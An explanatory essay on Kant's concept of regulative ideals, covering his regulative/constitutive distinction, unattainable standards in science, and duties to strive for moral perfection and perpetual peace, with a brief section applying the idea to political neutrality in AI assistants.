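# Regulative ideals: Kant's distinction and the rationality of aiming at standards no one can reach

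## What is a regulative ideal?

A regulative ideal is a standard of perfection that people use to guide and judge their conduct or inquiries, although no one can fully meet it. Immanuel Kant gave the idea its classic form in the *Critique of Pure Reason* (1781). The American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce and later philosophers of science applied it to truth, and moral and political philosophers have applied it to virtue, peace and agreement among citizens.

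Someone drawing a circle freehand, for example, cannot produce a perfect one. In geometry, every point of a circle lies at exactly the same distance from the centre, and the line has no width. Pencil lines have width, and hands shake. The definition still helps the person drawing judge which of two drawings is better and where to correct a drawing. If the radius should be 50 mm and the line on the left is only 48 mm from the centre, it should move out by 2 mm.

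To tell which drawing is better, we need a closeness measure, a rule for deciding which of two imperfect options is nearer to an ideal. Circles have several such measures. One is the largest distance from centre to line minus the smallest, which is zero for a perfect circle. Another is the average amount by which the distance from centre to line differs from 50 mm. For example, suppose drawing A stays exactly at 50 mm except for a dent covering a twentieth of the circle, where the line is at 46 mm. Drawing B wobbles gently between 49 and 51 mm all the way round. B is rounder by the first measure, with a difference of 2 mm against A's 4 mm, but A is rounder by the second, with an average of 0.2 mm against B's roughly 0.6 mm. Since every drawn circle is imperfect, two people can agree completely about what a perfect circle is and still rank drawings differently.

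### Ideals, goals and standards

An ideal is a conception of something complete or perfect of its kind. A goal is a state of affairs that someone acts to bring about, and they can stop once it comes about. A standard is something to compare things with, and people can use one without trying to bring anything about. For example, a judge at a dog show compares each dog with a written description of the breed without planning to produce a dog that matches it.

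An ideal can serve as a goal, a standard, or both, and much of the philosophical argument depends on which role it plays. The objection that it is irrational to pursue something unattainable applies to ideals used as goals. It has no obvious force against a teacher who uses the perfect circle only to mark drawings, though it may have some against a pupil who seems to be trying to draw one.

Kant's own example is the wise man, whom the Stoics, an ancient school of philosophy, held up as a model of complete wisdom. In Kant's account this man exists only in thought. We first judge ourselves by comparison with him and then reform ourselves accordingly, though we never attain his perfection. Kant did not grant that such ideals exist as objects, but he also refused to dismiss them as figments of the brain. He thought reason needs a concept of what is entirely complete in its kind to measure "the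 degree and the defects of the incomplete".

### Regulative and constitutive

In Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, a reviewer of Maeve Cooke's *Re-Presenting the Good Society*, a book of critical social theory, called the notion of a regulative ideal "frequently misunderstood and abused". Some of the confusion comes from the word "regulative".

A regulative principle is an instruction for how to proceed, without any claim that its object exists or that anyone can reach it. A constitutive principle is a claim about how objects are or must be. For air crash investigators, "Look for the cause of every crash" is a regulative principle, while "Every crash has a cause that investigators can find" is a constitutive one. A wreck too deep in the ocean for anyone to examine may refute the claim, but the instruction still applies to the next crash. Kant made the same distinction when he considered whether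 memory, imagination and the other capacities of the mind are fundamentally a single power. He wrote that we do not assert that there must be such a power, only that we must look for it.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kant's Critique of Metaphysics*, a principle of reason is constitutive for Kant when someone takes it to supply the concept of a real object, and regulative when it serves to guide inquiry. The difference often lies in how someone takes the principle rather than in its wording, so the same thought, such as that all of nature forms one system, can be either.

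Banham points out in *Regulative Principles and Regulative Ideas* that Kant uses the word "regulative" in two distinct ways in the *Critique*. Kant first applies it to the Analogies, a group of principles about how the things we experience connect in time. Much later in the book, he applies it to the ideas of reason, his term for concepts of a complete whole that experience can never supply. The notion of a regulative ideal comes from this later use.

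Readers today may well know the terms "regulative" and "constitutive" from the American philosopher John Searle, who uses them in a different sense, to distinguish two kinds of rule. In *Constitutive Rules*, Searle (2018) explains that a regulative rule governs an activity that would exist without the rule. Americans drive on the right, but people would still drive if no one had settled on a side. A constitutive rule helps to create the activity it governs. The king in chess moves one square at a time, and people who ignore that rule and enough of the others are not playing chess at all. Regulative rules are typically commands ("Drive on the right!"), while constitutive rules typically have the form "x counts as y in context c". For example, a one-square move counts as legal for the king but not for the knight. Searle dates his terminology to the 1950s and believes that the political philosopher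 John Rawls published the first version of the distinction in 1955, more than 170 years after Kant used the words.

Searle's distinction does not concern ideals or whether anyone can reach them. "Drive on the right" is regulative in his sense, and millions of drivers obey it perfectly every day. Kant's constitutive principles, in turn, do not create games or institutions. The principle that every event has a cause, for example, is not a convention that people could decide to drop. The two senses are easy to confuse. An editor who calls neutrality "constitutive of news reporting" probably means that a partisan article does not count as news, which is Searle's sense. In Kant's sense, the editor would be making the much bolder claim that fully neutral reports exist.

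### Ways of being out of reach

"Unattainable" means impossible to meet in full, and the obstacles can be of very different kinds.

Some ideals contradict themselves. One example is a flat map of the world on which every distance is true to scale. Every point on the equator is about 10,000 km from the North Pole, so the map would have to show the equator as a circle with a radius of 10,000 km to scale. On a flat sheet, that circle would have a circumference of 2π × 10,000, or about 62,800 km, but the real equator measures about 40,000 km. No amount of skill or money could produce this map, because its equator would need to have both lengths at once.

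Other ideals involve no contradiction but would violate natural law. One example is a heat engine that turns all its heat into work. If an engine takes in heat at 800 kelvin and gives off waste heat at 300 kelvin, thermodynamics limits the share it can convert to 1 − 300/800, or 62.5 per cent. The description of the Stoic wise man seems consistent, and no law of physics rules him out, but limited beings such as humans cannot match him. Kant thought our natural limitations so pervasive that even a novelist could not portray the wise man convincingly. The limitations would keep spoiling the illusion, and the failed portrait would make goodness itself look like a fiction.

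An ideal may also be out of reach only in practice. No census counts every resident of a country exactly once, because some people have no fixed address, some do not answer the door, and the budget runs out. But a complete count would break no law of logic or physics and require no superhuman virtue, and a richer or more patient government would come closer to one.

The last kind is odd because the ideal itself may be within reach, even though we cannot know that we have reached it. Kant described an inquirer who adopts a general rule provisionally and tests it against particular cases. Even if every case so far fits and the rule is true without exception, the inquirer cannot check all its possible consequences, and so cannot prove that it is true.

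One ideal can fall under several of these headings. No human hand can draw a perfect circle in pencil, and no machine could either, because any line of graphite has width. It still matters which obstacle is present, because that determines what could be done about it. More money might make the census achievable. The map's requirements contradict each other, so the only remedy is to ask for less, such as a flat map that keeps all its small angles true but distorts distances. People who argue about ideals sometimes establish one kind of impossibility and then assume another. The fact that nobody has achieved something so far is evidence of a practical obstacle, but only weak evidence of a deeper one.

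An unattainable ideal is approachable if people can come nearer to it, and the kind of obstacle that makes it unattainable does not settle whether they can. A perfect flat map is a contradiction, yet some world maps distort distances less than others. Absolute zero is physically out of reach, since no finite series of steps gets there, but physicists have cooled gases to less than a billionth of a degree above it. The engine in the example is approachable only up to a point, because engineers can work towards 62.5 per cent but not beyond it. Other ideals cannot be approached at all. Someone who sets out to reach the largest whole number and has counted to a billion has exactly as many numbers ahead as at the start. In each case, "nearer" depends on a measure of closeness, and where people have no such measure, or have several that conflict, it is unclear what they mean by progress.

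### The puzzle about AI assistants

AI assistants are a present-day case that brings these questions together. These programs, such as ChatGPT and Claude, answer requests in ordinary language. They use a large language model, which calculates from the text so far how probable each possible next word is (strictly, each next fragment of text). In training, developers first adjust these probabilities until the model predicts a vast body of human writing well. Then people compare sample answers, and the developers adjust the probabilities again towards the sort of answer these raters prefer. The software usually picks each word by a random draw weighted by these probabilities, so the same question can get different answers.

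*Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* (Fisher, Appel and colleagues, 2025) observes that political bias can enter at each of these points. Either the writing or the raters may lean one way, usually unintentionally but sometimes by design. Because each answer is drawn at random, a model that is neutral on average can still be partisan in a single answer. An assistant that recommends one party in half of its conversations and the rival party in the other half would be balanced on average, but every user would have received a partisan recommendation.

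Fisher and colleagues define political neutrality as not favouring some political viewpoints over others. They argue, on philosophical and technical grounds, that no AI system can achieve it completely, and they doubt that it is desirable in every setting. But they still want developers to pursue it, partly because studies have found that biased models can shift their users' political opinions. They rely on the philosopher Joseph Raz, who wrote that neutrality "can be a matter of degree", and propose eight techniques for approximating it, including refusing to answer, laying out all the reasonable views, and openly labelling an answer's bias. They describe these approximations as practical proxies. A proxy here is a measurable stand-in for an ideal that no one can measure directly.

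If an assistant cannot be fully neutral, does it make sense for its makers to aim at neutrality?

People still try to draw round circles freehand even though perfect roundness is impossible, which suggests that it can be rational to aim at a standard no one can reach. But they can check with a ruler how close a circle comes to being round, and it is harder to tell how close an answer comes to being neutral. Suppose a user asks whether abortion should be legal, and one assistant declines to answer while another sets out five positions at equal length. In comparing these techniques, Fisher and colleagues mark refusal down on usefulness and on the user's freedom to get information, and they mark the many-views answer down on safety and clarity. Both pass on fairness, which they define as impartial treatment of all viewpoints. The comparison may be a sensible guide to the trade-offs, but it does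 not settle which answer is more neutral.

A company could write neutrality into its published principles, reply to every critic that no system is perfect, and leave its training unchanged. Neutrality would then be a comforting fiction, a professed ideal that reassures the people who hold it without changing or testing what they do. An ideal that no one can meet is easy to misuse this way because falling short of it doesn't prove that anyone failed to try.

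## What did Kant mean by regulative and constitutive principles?

Kant gives his fullest account of regulative ideas in the Appendix to the Transcendental Dialectic, the part of the *Critique of Pure Reason* where he attacks earlier metaphysics. By then he has argued that nobody can know whether the soul is a simple, lasting substance or whether God exists, and that disputes about the beginning of the universe rest on a mistake. He then asks what use the ideas behind these questions still have. He expects them to have a proper use because he thinks that they come from the nature of human reason and that our natural capacities are sound when we use them correctly.

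### Sensibility, understanding and reason

Kant distinguishes three capacities involved in knowledge. Sensibility is the capacity to receive impressions, always in space and time. The understanding is the capacity to bring those impressions under concepts and make judgements. Someone who sees a reddish gleam, for example, can judge that a wire is copper. Reason is the capacity to draw inferences and to connect judgements under more general ones. The same person can use it to infer that the wire will carry a current, since copper is a metal and metals conduct electricity. Kant often writes about reason as if it were a person with wishes and interests, but his claims concern what people do when they reason.

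Someone who asks why metals conduct can be told that some of their electrons are free to move, and can then ask why those electrons are free. Each answer names a condition, something on which the fact in question depends. Each condition has conditions of its own, so stopping at any of them leaves something unexplained. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the result as a demand for ultimate explanation. Only the "unconditioned", which depends on nothing further and so completes the series, would meet that demand.

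We can never reach the end of the series in experience. Everything we perceive has a place in space and time among other things, so we can always ask what came before it or what lies beyond it. Even if astronomers found an event with no trace of anything earlier, that would not show that nothing came before it.

The trouble starts when people turn the instruction "Look for the unconditioned" into the claim that if something conditioned exists, the unconditioned exists too. As the Stanford Encyclopedia explains, the metaphysicians whom Kant criticises took this claim about the world for granted. Kant thinks it will keep seeming true even to people who have seen through it, just as the rising moon looks large even to an astronomer. Those people can still follow the instruction without believing the claim.

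In the study of nature, following a regulative principle means looking for systematic unity, in which pieces of knowledge are connected by shared principles. For example, a list of high-tide times for fifty harbours doesn't show how the times are related. The law of gravitation, together with the shape of the coast and the sea floor, connects them and allows predictions for a harbour that isn't on the list. Kant holds that we bring the idea of such a system to nature rather than finding it there. We use the idea to guide our questions about nature, and count our knowledge as defective while it falls short of it.

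Kant's example is the chemistry of his day. He notes that nobody ever finds pure earth, pure water or pure air, but chemists need these concepts to work out what each contributes to an effect. In a modern example, pure water freezes at 0 °C and ordinary seawater at about −1.9 °C, so the dissolved salt lowers the freezing point by about 1.9 degrees. The reference point is perfectly pure water, although every real sample contains traces of something else.

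### The point behind the mirror

Kant compares the goal of complete unity to a *focus imaginarius*, or imaginary point (A644/B672, meaning page 644 of the first edition and page 672 of the second). He pictures the rules we have found in nature as lines that converge on this point. It lies outside all possible experience, and our concepts do not really come from it. But directing them towards it gives them the greatest possible unity and lets them cover the greatest possible range of things.

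He explains this with a mirror. Suppose you face a flat mirror on a wall, and a lamp stands behind you, 3 metres from the glass. Light from the lamp bounces off the mirror into your eyes. If you extended those rays straight back, they would meet 3 metres behind the mirror, so the lamp seems to be there. No lamp is there, but the illusion lets you see what is behind your back. Understanding how mirrors work doesn't make the image go away, but it does stop you from believing that there is a lamp behind the mirror.

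In this comparison, the lamp that seems to be behind the glass stands for the supposed object of an idea, such as a divine designer, and the things behind your back stand for the parts of nature that nobody has examined yet. The comparison is limited because you can turn round and check the image against the lamp, but nobody can look at nature as a complete system. Investigators can only check whether the particular connections that the idea led them to look for exist.

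Kant had already used the term *focus imaginarius* (imaginary focus) in *Dreams of a Spirit-Seer* (1766) to explain how visionaries take products of their own imagination for things outside them. In the *Critique of Pure Reason* (1781), he considered such a point indispensable, as long as no one mistakes it for a real object.

### Three principles for finding unity

Kant divides the search for unity into three principles. Homogeneity requires us to look for what different kinds of thing have in common, and so group species under a wider genus. Specification requires us to look for further differences within every kind. Continuity, which he also calls affinity, requires us to look for intermediate steps between one kind and the next.

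Kant again takes his examples from chemistry. Chemists had reduced all salts to acids and alkalis and were trying to show that even these were forms of one material. They had cut the kinds of earth to three and then to two, and still suspected that there was only one. Kant remarks that people have always wanted unity so badly that they needed restraint more than encouragement. The principle of specification provides that restraint. He says chemists discovered that absorbent earths were of different kinds only because they were already looking for differences that their senses did not show them. Later chemists found both variety and unity. They now recognise 118 elements, and the atoms of all of them consist of protons, neutrons and electrons.

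According to Kant, we can always specify a kind further by dividing it into narrower kinds, even if nobody has a reason to. A concept contains only what several things share, so it never picks out a single individual. "Spaniel" leaves coat, size and temperament open, and "brown spaniel" leaves nearly as much open.

Continuity is the strangest of the three, because Kant says that nothing in nature matches it. Actual species are separate, he argues, because perfectly smooth transitions would require infinitely many intermediate species between any two, which he considers impossible. The principle also gives no guidance on how far to look for intermediate forms, or by what method. He makes the same point about the ladder of created beings, Leibniz's doctrine that all creatures form one unbroken series. The rungs we observe are much too far apart to support the doctrine, but Kant still calls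 it an excellent policy to look for such an order.

### From circles to comets

Kant's best example of the principles at work is how astronomers discovered the shapes of orbits. They begin with imperfect observations and take the planets to move in circles, then notice deviations. Kant says that we then look for a rule that transforms the circle, through all the intermediate degrees, into the observed orbit, instead of treating each deviation as a separate oddity. This leads us to the ellipse. Comets deviate even further from the circle and, as far as observers could tell, did not return. So we suppose that they follow parabolas, which within the range of our observations look just like very long ellipses.

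Modern notation makes the family resemblance visible. If r is the distance from the Sun and θ is the angle measured from the point of closest approach, a single formula covers every case:

r = p / (1 + e cos θ)

Here p sets the size of the orbit and e, its eccentricity, sets the shape. When e is 0, r always equals p and the orbit is a circle. When e is between 0 and 1, the orbit is an ellipse. For Mars, e is about 0.09, and the planet's greatest distance from the Sun is about 1.2 times its smallest. For Halley's comet, e is about 0.97, and the ratio is roughly 60. When e is 1, the denominator is zero at θ = 180°, so the orbit never closes and is a parabola. When e is greater than 1, the orbit is a hyperbola.

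Once the orbits form one family, we can look for one cause, which is how Kant says we arrive at gravitation. We then use gravitation to explain the remaining irregularities. Finally, we imagine comets on hyperbolic paths that leave the solar system and travel from sun to sun, which Kant thought experience could not confirm. He was too pessimistic, because in 2017 astronomers tracked an object called 'Oumuamua through the solar system on a hyperbolic path with an eccentricity of about 1.2, and concluded that it had come from interstellar space.

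Kant's account simplifies the history. Johannes Kepler tried an egg-shaped orbit for Mars before he settled on the ellipse. Both shapes depart gradually from a circle, so the principle of continuity gave no reason to prefer one to the other, and Kepler needed the observations to decide. The principle only indicated what sort of curve to try next, and a regulative principle should do no more than that.

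Right after this example, at A663/B691, Kant says that reason follows its ideas only "asymptotically", coming ever closer without reaching them. In the same way, as x grows from 10 to 100 to 1,000, 1/x shrinks from 0.1 to 0.01 to 0.001 but never reaches zero. We know exactly how far 1/x is from zero, but nobody knows how far present-day physics is from a complete system, so the comparison illustrates direction better than distance. Kant does offer a partial measure of closeness later in the Appendix, where he says we should think ourselves nearer to unity only in proportion to the unity we can verify by experience. By that measure, a law that correctly predicts the paths of both planets and comets is progress, but an untested conviction that everything is one is not.

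Investigators might not need the idea of an unreachable end point. The rule "Whenever you find something composite, look for simpler parts" gives a physicist an endless task without mentioning anything absolutely simple, and "Look for a more general law" works in the same way. Kant answers that we can form a definite thought of a maximum, because we leave out every limiting condition, whereas anything short of the maximum leaves open how much unity to demand. This may explain why the idea is convenient, but it hardly shows that nobody could manage with comparative rules like these two.

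A more ambitious defence starts from Kant's logic lectures, where he distinguishes having a concept of something from comprehending it. I can recognise a lunar eclipse when I see one, but I comprehend it only when I know the path of the Moon and can see why the eclipse had to happen. On this reading, the ideas make explanation possible, and everyone, including scientists, relies on them whenever they grasp why something is so. The argument is weakest where it moves from partial to complete explanation. People seem able to understand that the Earth's shadow darkens the Moon without any notion of an explanation that leaves nothing to explain.

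### "As if"

In the second half of the Appendix, Kant gives an "as if" instruction for each of the ideas of the soul, the world and God. Psychologists should connect mental events as if they all belonged to one simple, lasting subject. Students of nature should trace causes as if the series had no first member. We should view everything in the world as if it came from a single supreme intelligence.

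Kant does not take these instructions as permission to use the soul or God in explanations. For him, we must explain mental events by other mental events, never by the simplicity of the soul, and the order of nature by natural causes, using the idea of a wise author only to guide what sort of order we look for. His example is the Earth's bulge at the equator, where modern measurements put the radius about 21 km greater than at the poles. He thought that without this bulge, mountains thrown up by earthquakes would noticeably shift the Earth's axis. The bulge looks like a wise arrangement, and someone who expects such arrangements may notice its benefit. But Kant observes that we explain it without hesitation by the equilibrium of a spinning Earth that was once fluid.

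Kant justifies thinking in this way about a being we know nothing about by distinguishing, at A676/B704, between assuming something relatively and assuming it absolutely. To assume a supreme intelligence absolutely is to assume that it exists and has certain properties. To assume it relatively is to use the thought of it only to connect things in the world, and to describe it by analogy with things we know, such as human minds. We may have good grounds for the relative assumption without having any right to the absolute one.

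Kant also gives a test for which assumption someone is making. He says that when we find a purposeful arrangement, it should make no difference to us whether we say that God wisely willed it or that nature wisely arranged it. If replacing one statement with the other would change how a biologist studies the eye, the biologist has begun to treat the idea as a fact. Kant thought this error led to either "lazy reason", which ends inquiry too soon, or "perverted reason", which forces purposes onto nature.

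Kant claims that the idea, used relatively, can always help and never harm. At worst, we look for a purpose and find only a mechanism. An anatomist can be wrong about what an organ is for, but nobody can prove that it has no purpose. He is too optimistic, because searching takes time. Biologists still learn from asking what an organ is for, though they appeal to natural selection instead of a designer. But someone who looked for the benefit of every feature would spend years on by-products of growth and remnants from distant ancestors.

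### Why opposite maxims can both be right

The principle of homogeneity is to look for sameness, and the principle of specification is to look for difference. Both can be good advice, even for one botanist studying the same plants on the same afternoon. They would conflict if they were claims about the world, because "all these plants are at bottom one species" and "these plants belong to seven species" cannot both be true.

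Kant calls such instructions maxims of reason because they rest on our interest in completing our knowledge, not on insight into the object. He thinks many scientific disputes come from overlooking this. For example, some of his contemporaries held that nations and families have fixed hereditary characters, while others attributed all the differences to outward circumstances. Each side believed it had seen into the nature of things, when in fact one preferred variety and the other unity. As long as both sides treat their preferences as knowledge, he says, the dispute delays the discovery of truth.

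This does not settle particular disputes, such as whether a given trait is inherited. Those are factual questions, and evidence has since settled many of them. Kant's point applies to the general policies, which remain useful whichever way a particular case turns out. The policies can still compete for resources, since a laboratory with money for one project may have to choose between looking for a common cause and looking for exceptions. But choosing which to do first does not contradict anyone who would choose differently.

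### The other use of "regulative"

Kant first applied the word "regulative" to the Analogies of Experience, which state that substance persists through change, that every change has a cause, and that things existing at the same time interact. As Banham explains, Kant contrasts them with principles about size and intensity, which are constitutive because they provide a procedure for constructing quantities.

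Kant took the name "analogy" from proportions in mathematics. In 2 : 4 = 3 : x, we can calculate the fourth term, 6, from the other three. If a window breaks, the causal principle lets us know in advance that something caused it and gives us a rule for seeking the cause among earlier events, but we cannot use it to calculate whether the cause was a football or a gust of wind. This is why the Analogies are only regulative for intuition, Kant's word for what the senses present to us directly.

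In the Appendix, Kant nevertheless calls the Analogies constitutive in respect of experience, by which he means more than a stream of perceptions. My perceptions follow one another both when I look over a house from roof to cellar and when I watch a ship drift downstream, but the house stays the same while the ship moves. Kant argues that we can tell these cases apart only because we take events to follow one another according to a rule, and so the causal principle helps to make experience of events possible. No idea of reason has this role. Kant says in the Appendix that principles of pure reason can never be constitutive in respect of empirical concepts, because nothing we could perceive would correspond to those principles.

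According to Banham, the Kant scholar Paul Guyer concludes that Kant has no good way of separating the two groups of principles. Guyer takes "regulative" to mean indeterminate, since the causal principle implies that there is some cause without specifying which. Banham replies that this reading rests on a single remark, and that Kant is separating rules for constructing quantities from rules for connecting perceptions. He does think that indeterminacy distinguishes ideas from the concepts of the understanding, because those concepts apply directly to objects, whereas an idea gives us only something to approximate. When we apply the causal principle, we look for a particular earlier event and may well find it, but we will never find the complete unity we seek when we follow an idea.

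### Advice about method or a claim about nature?

Kant's text can support either the reading that the three principles merely advise investigators or the reading that they also presuppose that nature really has the unity investigators are looking for. Kant says that the principles rest on the interest of reason, and he recommends them as heuristics, or aids to discovery. But he also says that they have "objective but indeterminate validity", and that we have no choice but to presuppose the systematic unity of nature.

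Many readers accept Kant's advice to look for unity in nature but treat his stronger statements as exaggeration. Kant anticipates this reading and argues that it would make no sense to tell people to treat the variety of nature as disguised unity while allowing that there may be no unity there. This argument is weak, because someone who has lost their keys can sensibly search the car without presupposing that the keys are in it. Guyer makes a similar objection to a related argument of Kant's. He argues that inquiry requires only that we have no reason to think nature chaotic, and that our need for a system is not evidence that there is one.

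Kant's better argument concerns concepts. Suppose that the things we perceive differed so much in content that even the sharpest mind could find no similarity between any two of them. Then we could not form the concept of a kind, or any other general concept, and without concepts there would be no understanding and no experience. Some defenders of the stronger reading develop this argument by asking what having a concept involves. Someone who judges that an animal is a dog can infer that it is a mammal, that it needs food and that it may bite. If "dog" fell under no wider kind and covered no variety, we could not make these inferences, and calling something a dog would tell us nothing about it. On this view, everyone who applies a concept depends on homogeneity and specification, not only scientists.

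Banham takes this side. He points out that anyone who regards the ideas as merely heuristic must reject what Kant says about homogeneity. He also agrees with another interpreter, Ido Geiger, that systematic unity is a necessary condition of experience without being constitutive of it. We could not form or apply empirical concepts without this unity, but it is not constitutive because the complete system never appears in experience.

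Another reading compares the principles to moral commands, which bind us whatever the world is like. This would explain why we ought to keep looking for unity after repeated failures. But for Kant, a moral command holds unconditionally for every rational being, while an investigator has to take account of what the investigation finds. A chemist who found evidence of more than two earths, for example, would have no duty to keep insisting that there are only two.

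The argument from concepts is sound, but it establishes only that nature must have some unity, not that its unity must be complete. In a world with forty unrelated families of things, each under its own unrelated set of laws, there would be plenty of similarities within each family, and the inhabitants could form concepts and draw inferences. Kant concedes that we cannot tell in advance how much sameness nature contains. So the two readings may each be right about a different part of the principle, since some unity in nature is a condition of thinking about it at all, while complete unity is a goal for research.

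### Does the guide have to be true?

Kant scholars also disagree about whether people who use an idea regulatively are assuming something false. Some say the assumption is always false and the ideas are useful fictions. Others say it is true but vague, for example that nature is systematic to some unknown degree. Still others say the assumption is like a hypothesis and could be true.

The case for falsehood is strongest for the idea of the world as a complete whole. Kant argues that the series of events in space and time never exists as a finished total and so has no total size, which makes "the world is finite" and "the world is infinite" both false. He compares this to a thing with no smell, which smells neither good nor bad. So when he tells us to proceed as if the series of causes were endless, he recommends an assumption that he has already rejected as a description. The continuity of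 species is a similar case, since he says that an infinite number of intermediate forms is impossible.

Kant says that the ideas of the soul and God, by contrast, contain no contradiction, and that someone who denies that their objects are possible knows as little as someone who affirms it. A person who studies nature as if a supreme intelligence had arranged it may therefore be assuming the truth. Some of Kant's ideas about the world aren't known to be false either. A free cause, for example, might exist outside the series of events in time. It therefore seems best to stop looking for one answer that fits every idea.

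A regulative principle can be about nature without anyone claiming to know that it is true of nature. For example, "There is a common cause behind these effects" is about the effects, but a researcher can use it as a guide without deciding whether it is true. So Kant can say that regulative principles have objective validity without meaning that we assume something true but vague when we use them, although his statement is the main source of that view's appeal.

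Those who treat the ideas as fictions have to explain why a fiction should bind anyone and how we could tell progress from merely making a system neater, while those who think the ideas refer to real things risk bringing back the metaphysics that Kant rejected. One attempted compromise treats the ideas as placeholders for the world as it is apart from any human perspective. Inquiry then has a target outside itself, though we can't say anything definite about it as a whole.

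A known falsehood can be a reliable guide if people are careful about what they infer from it. Celestial navigators calculate as if all the stars lay on one sphere centred on the Earth. No such sphere exists, but the calculation gives the ship's position correctly because it uses only the stars' directions. A navigator who used the sphere to work out the stars' distances would wrongly conclude that they are all equally far away.

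## Can there be a duty to pursue a moral or political ideal no one can reach?

Physicists do nothing wrong if they never complete the system of nature. Moral ideals seem different, because we blame people who don't do what they ought to do, and it is hard to see how anyone could deserve blame for failing to do the impossible.

Philosophers sum up this thought as "ought implies can": people have a duty to do something only if they are able to do it. A passer-by who cannot swim has no duty to swim out to a drowning child, though she may well have a duty to shout for help. Applied to moral perfection, the principle gives a short argument:

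1. If people ought to do something, they can do it.
2. No human being can be morally perfect.
3. So it is not the case that any human being ought to be morally perfect.

The argument is valid, and Kant accepts both premises. In *The Metaphysical Elements of Ethics*, which introduces the second part of his *Metaphysics of Morals* (1797), he writes that a person must judge that he can do what the moral law unconditionally commands, and that he can do it now rather than later. He also thinks no human being has a holy will, meaning a will with no inclination to break that law. Yet he writes about a duty concerning moral perfection.

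### The sage and the republic

Kant's Stoic wise man (A569/B597) is consistent with the argument as long as he serves only as a standard, because someone can fall short of him without breaking a duty to match him. But Kant also wants us to reform ourselves by comparison with him, and a standard alone does not create a duty to improve.

Kant's political example is Plato's ideal republic (A316/B372). He complains that people treat it as the standard example of an idle thinker's fantasy, and he defends a version of it, a constitution that gives each person the greatest freedom compatible with everyone else's. He thinks lawmakers should base every law on this idea, even if no state ever matches it. He also suggests a rough measure of how close a state is to the idea, since he expects punishments to become rarer as it gets closer. The measure is unreliable on its own, because punishments are also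 rare where the police are lazy or the population is terrified.

Kant warns against using past experience to dismiss the idea, because bad laws may have produced that experience. For example, a government that bans public meetings cannot fairly cite its subjects' political inexperience as proof that they are unfit to govern themselves. Kant adds that nobody should decide in advance where improvement must stop, since free beings can pass any limit set for them.

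Nevertheless, Kant gives subjects no right to impose the ideal by force. In an appendix to *Kant's Philosophy of Law*, the English version of the first part of the *Metaphysics of Morals*, he says that nothing in experience adequately corresponds to the idea of a perfect constitution. He concludes that people must obey even a badly flawed constitution, while those in power gradually reform it. If the rulers never reform it, their subjects can only complain. This ban on resistance follows from Kant's view that an authority is not supreme if people may lawfully resist it. Someone who rejects that view could use the same ideal to justify resistance.

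### A duty to strive

Kant answers the argument about moral perfection in two ways. In the *Critique of Practical Reason* (1788), he keeps the demand for perfection. Nobody can be holy at any moment of life, he says, so we can meet the demand only through endless progress, which requires an immortal soul. God, who does not experience time, sees the whole of this progress at once and can count it as complete.

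An infinite series helps to explain this. The total of 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … is less than 1 after any finite number of terms, but mathematicians assign the whole series the sum 1. So an endless series can have a property that none of its stages has. But the person making the progress is still imperfect at every moment, which is hard to reconcile with a duty to be perfect. The solution also doesn't help people who doubt that they are immortal.

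In the *Metaphysics of Morals* (6:446 in the standard German edition), Kant instead changes what the duty requires. He says that human beings have a duty to strive for moral perfection, but not to reach it in this life. He therefore accepts the argument's conclusion that nobody has a duty to be perfect. The duty to strive escapes the argument because people can strive for something they cannot reach, just as the passer-by can shout for help although she cannot swim.

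A duty to strive could be very easy to satisfy if any small effort counted. Kant tries to prevent this by saying the duty is strict in quality but wide in degree. A salesman who tells twelve lies a week may not adopt six lies a week as his standard, because he must strive for complete honesty. But given human frailty, the duty doesn't specify how much progress he must make by a certain date.

If he does get down to six lies, each is still wrong, because he could have avoided it. Even if nobody can live a perfect life, it does not follow that any particular lapse was unavoidable. Suppose someone has a 999 in 1,000 chance of resisting each temptation and faces 10,000 temptations in a lifetime. If the cases are independent, the chance of resisting all of them is 0.999 to the power of 10,000, or about 1 in 22,000. This person will almost certainly do something wrong, but "nobody's perfect" is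 still a poor excuse for any one of the lies.

Friendship raises the same problem. Kant defines perfect friendship as a union of two people through equal mutual love and respect. He doubts that people can achieve it, partly because neither friend can be sure that the other's feelings are equal, and partly because love draws people together while respect keeps them at a distance. Wike's *Kantian Friendship* discusses the charge that this makes friendship the only one of our duties that is impossible. But if the duty is to strive for such a friendship, it is no more impossible than the duty of moral perfection. Two friends can become more candid and considerate even if they cannot be sure that their affection is equal.

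### Perpetual peace

Kant takes the title of *Toward Perpetual Peace* (1795) from the sign of a Dutch inn, which had those words above a picture of a graveyard. The German preposition can mean "to" or "toward", and the English translator chose "toward" because Kant sees perpetual peace as something to approach rather than attain. Kant sets a high standard for peace, defining it as the end of all hostilities. A treaty whose signatories secretly keep a grievance for a future war is therefore only a ceasefire.

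As Kleingeld explains in *Kant's theory of peace*, Kant thinks true peace is possible only when states are republics and belong to a voluntary league that promotes peace. He expects republics to be cautious about war because their citizens, who must consent to it, would have to fight, pay for it and repair the damage. A monarch who treats the state as his property can declare war without giving up his banquets or hunts.

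Although Kant doubts that anyone can achieve complete peace, he asks governments to take particular steps that they can complete. They must immediately stop making treaties with secret reservations and using assassins. They may take longer to abolish standing armies, or to restore the freedom of states they acquired by purchase or inheritance, but only if haste would defeat the purpose. They may not postpone these steps to the "Greek calends", a Roman expression for "never".

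Two years later, in the *Metaphysics of Morals* (6:350), he explains why he considers perpetual peace unachievable. States without a common authority are in a lawless condition, in which each judges its own case, and only a universal union of states could end it. But a union that covered too large an area could no longer govern and protect its members, and if the world divided into several unions, they could go to war with one another. Kant adds that we can still act on the principles of forming alliances and coming continually nearer to peace, and that we have a duty to do so.

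This claim is about the limits of government, not a proof that the idea of peace contradicts itself. It also depended on the technology of the time, since in 1797 most messages travelled no faster than a horse or a ship. A world government might still be unworkable or tyrannical for other reasons, but that would need a separate argument.

### When nobody has proved it impossible

Four pages later, at 6:354, Kant seems to justify the duty differently. He says that we have a duty to act as if perpetual peace were achievable, though not to believe that it is. This duty holds even if there is not the slightest theoretical likelihood of success, as long as nobody can demonstrate that perpetual peace is impossible. He grounds it in the "irrevocable veto" of moral reason: "There shall be no war."

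An aim does not become a duty merely because no one has proved it impossible. Nobody has proved it impossible for every human being to learn to juggle seven balls, but we have no duty to bring that about. The prohibition of war provides the reason to pursue peace, and a proof that peace is impossible would defeat that reason. In an earlier essay on theory and practice (1793), Kant argues that past failures do not prove impossibility. He says that they would not justify giving up even a technical aim such as balloon flight, which the Montgolfier brothers had achieved ten years before, and still less a moral one.

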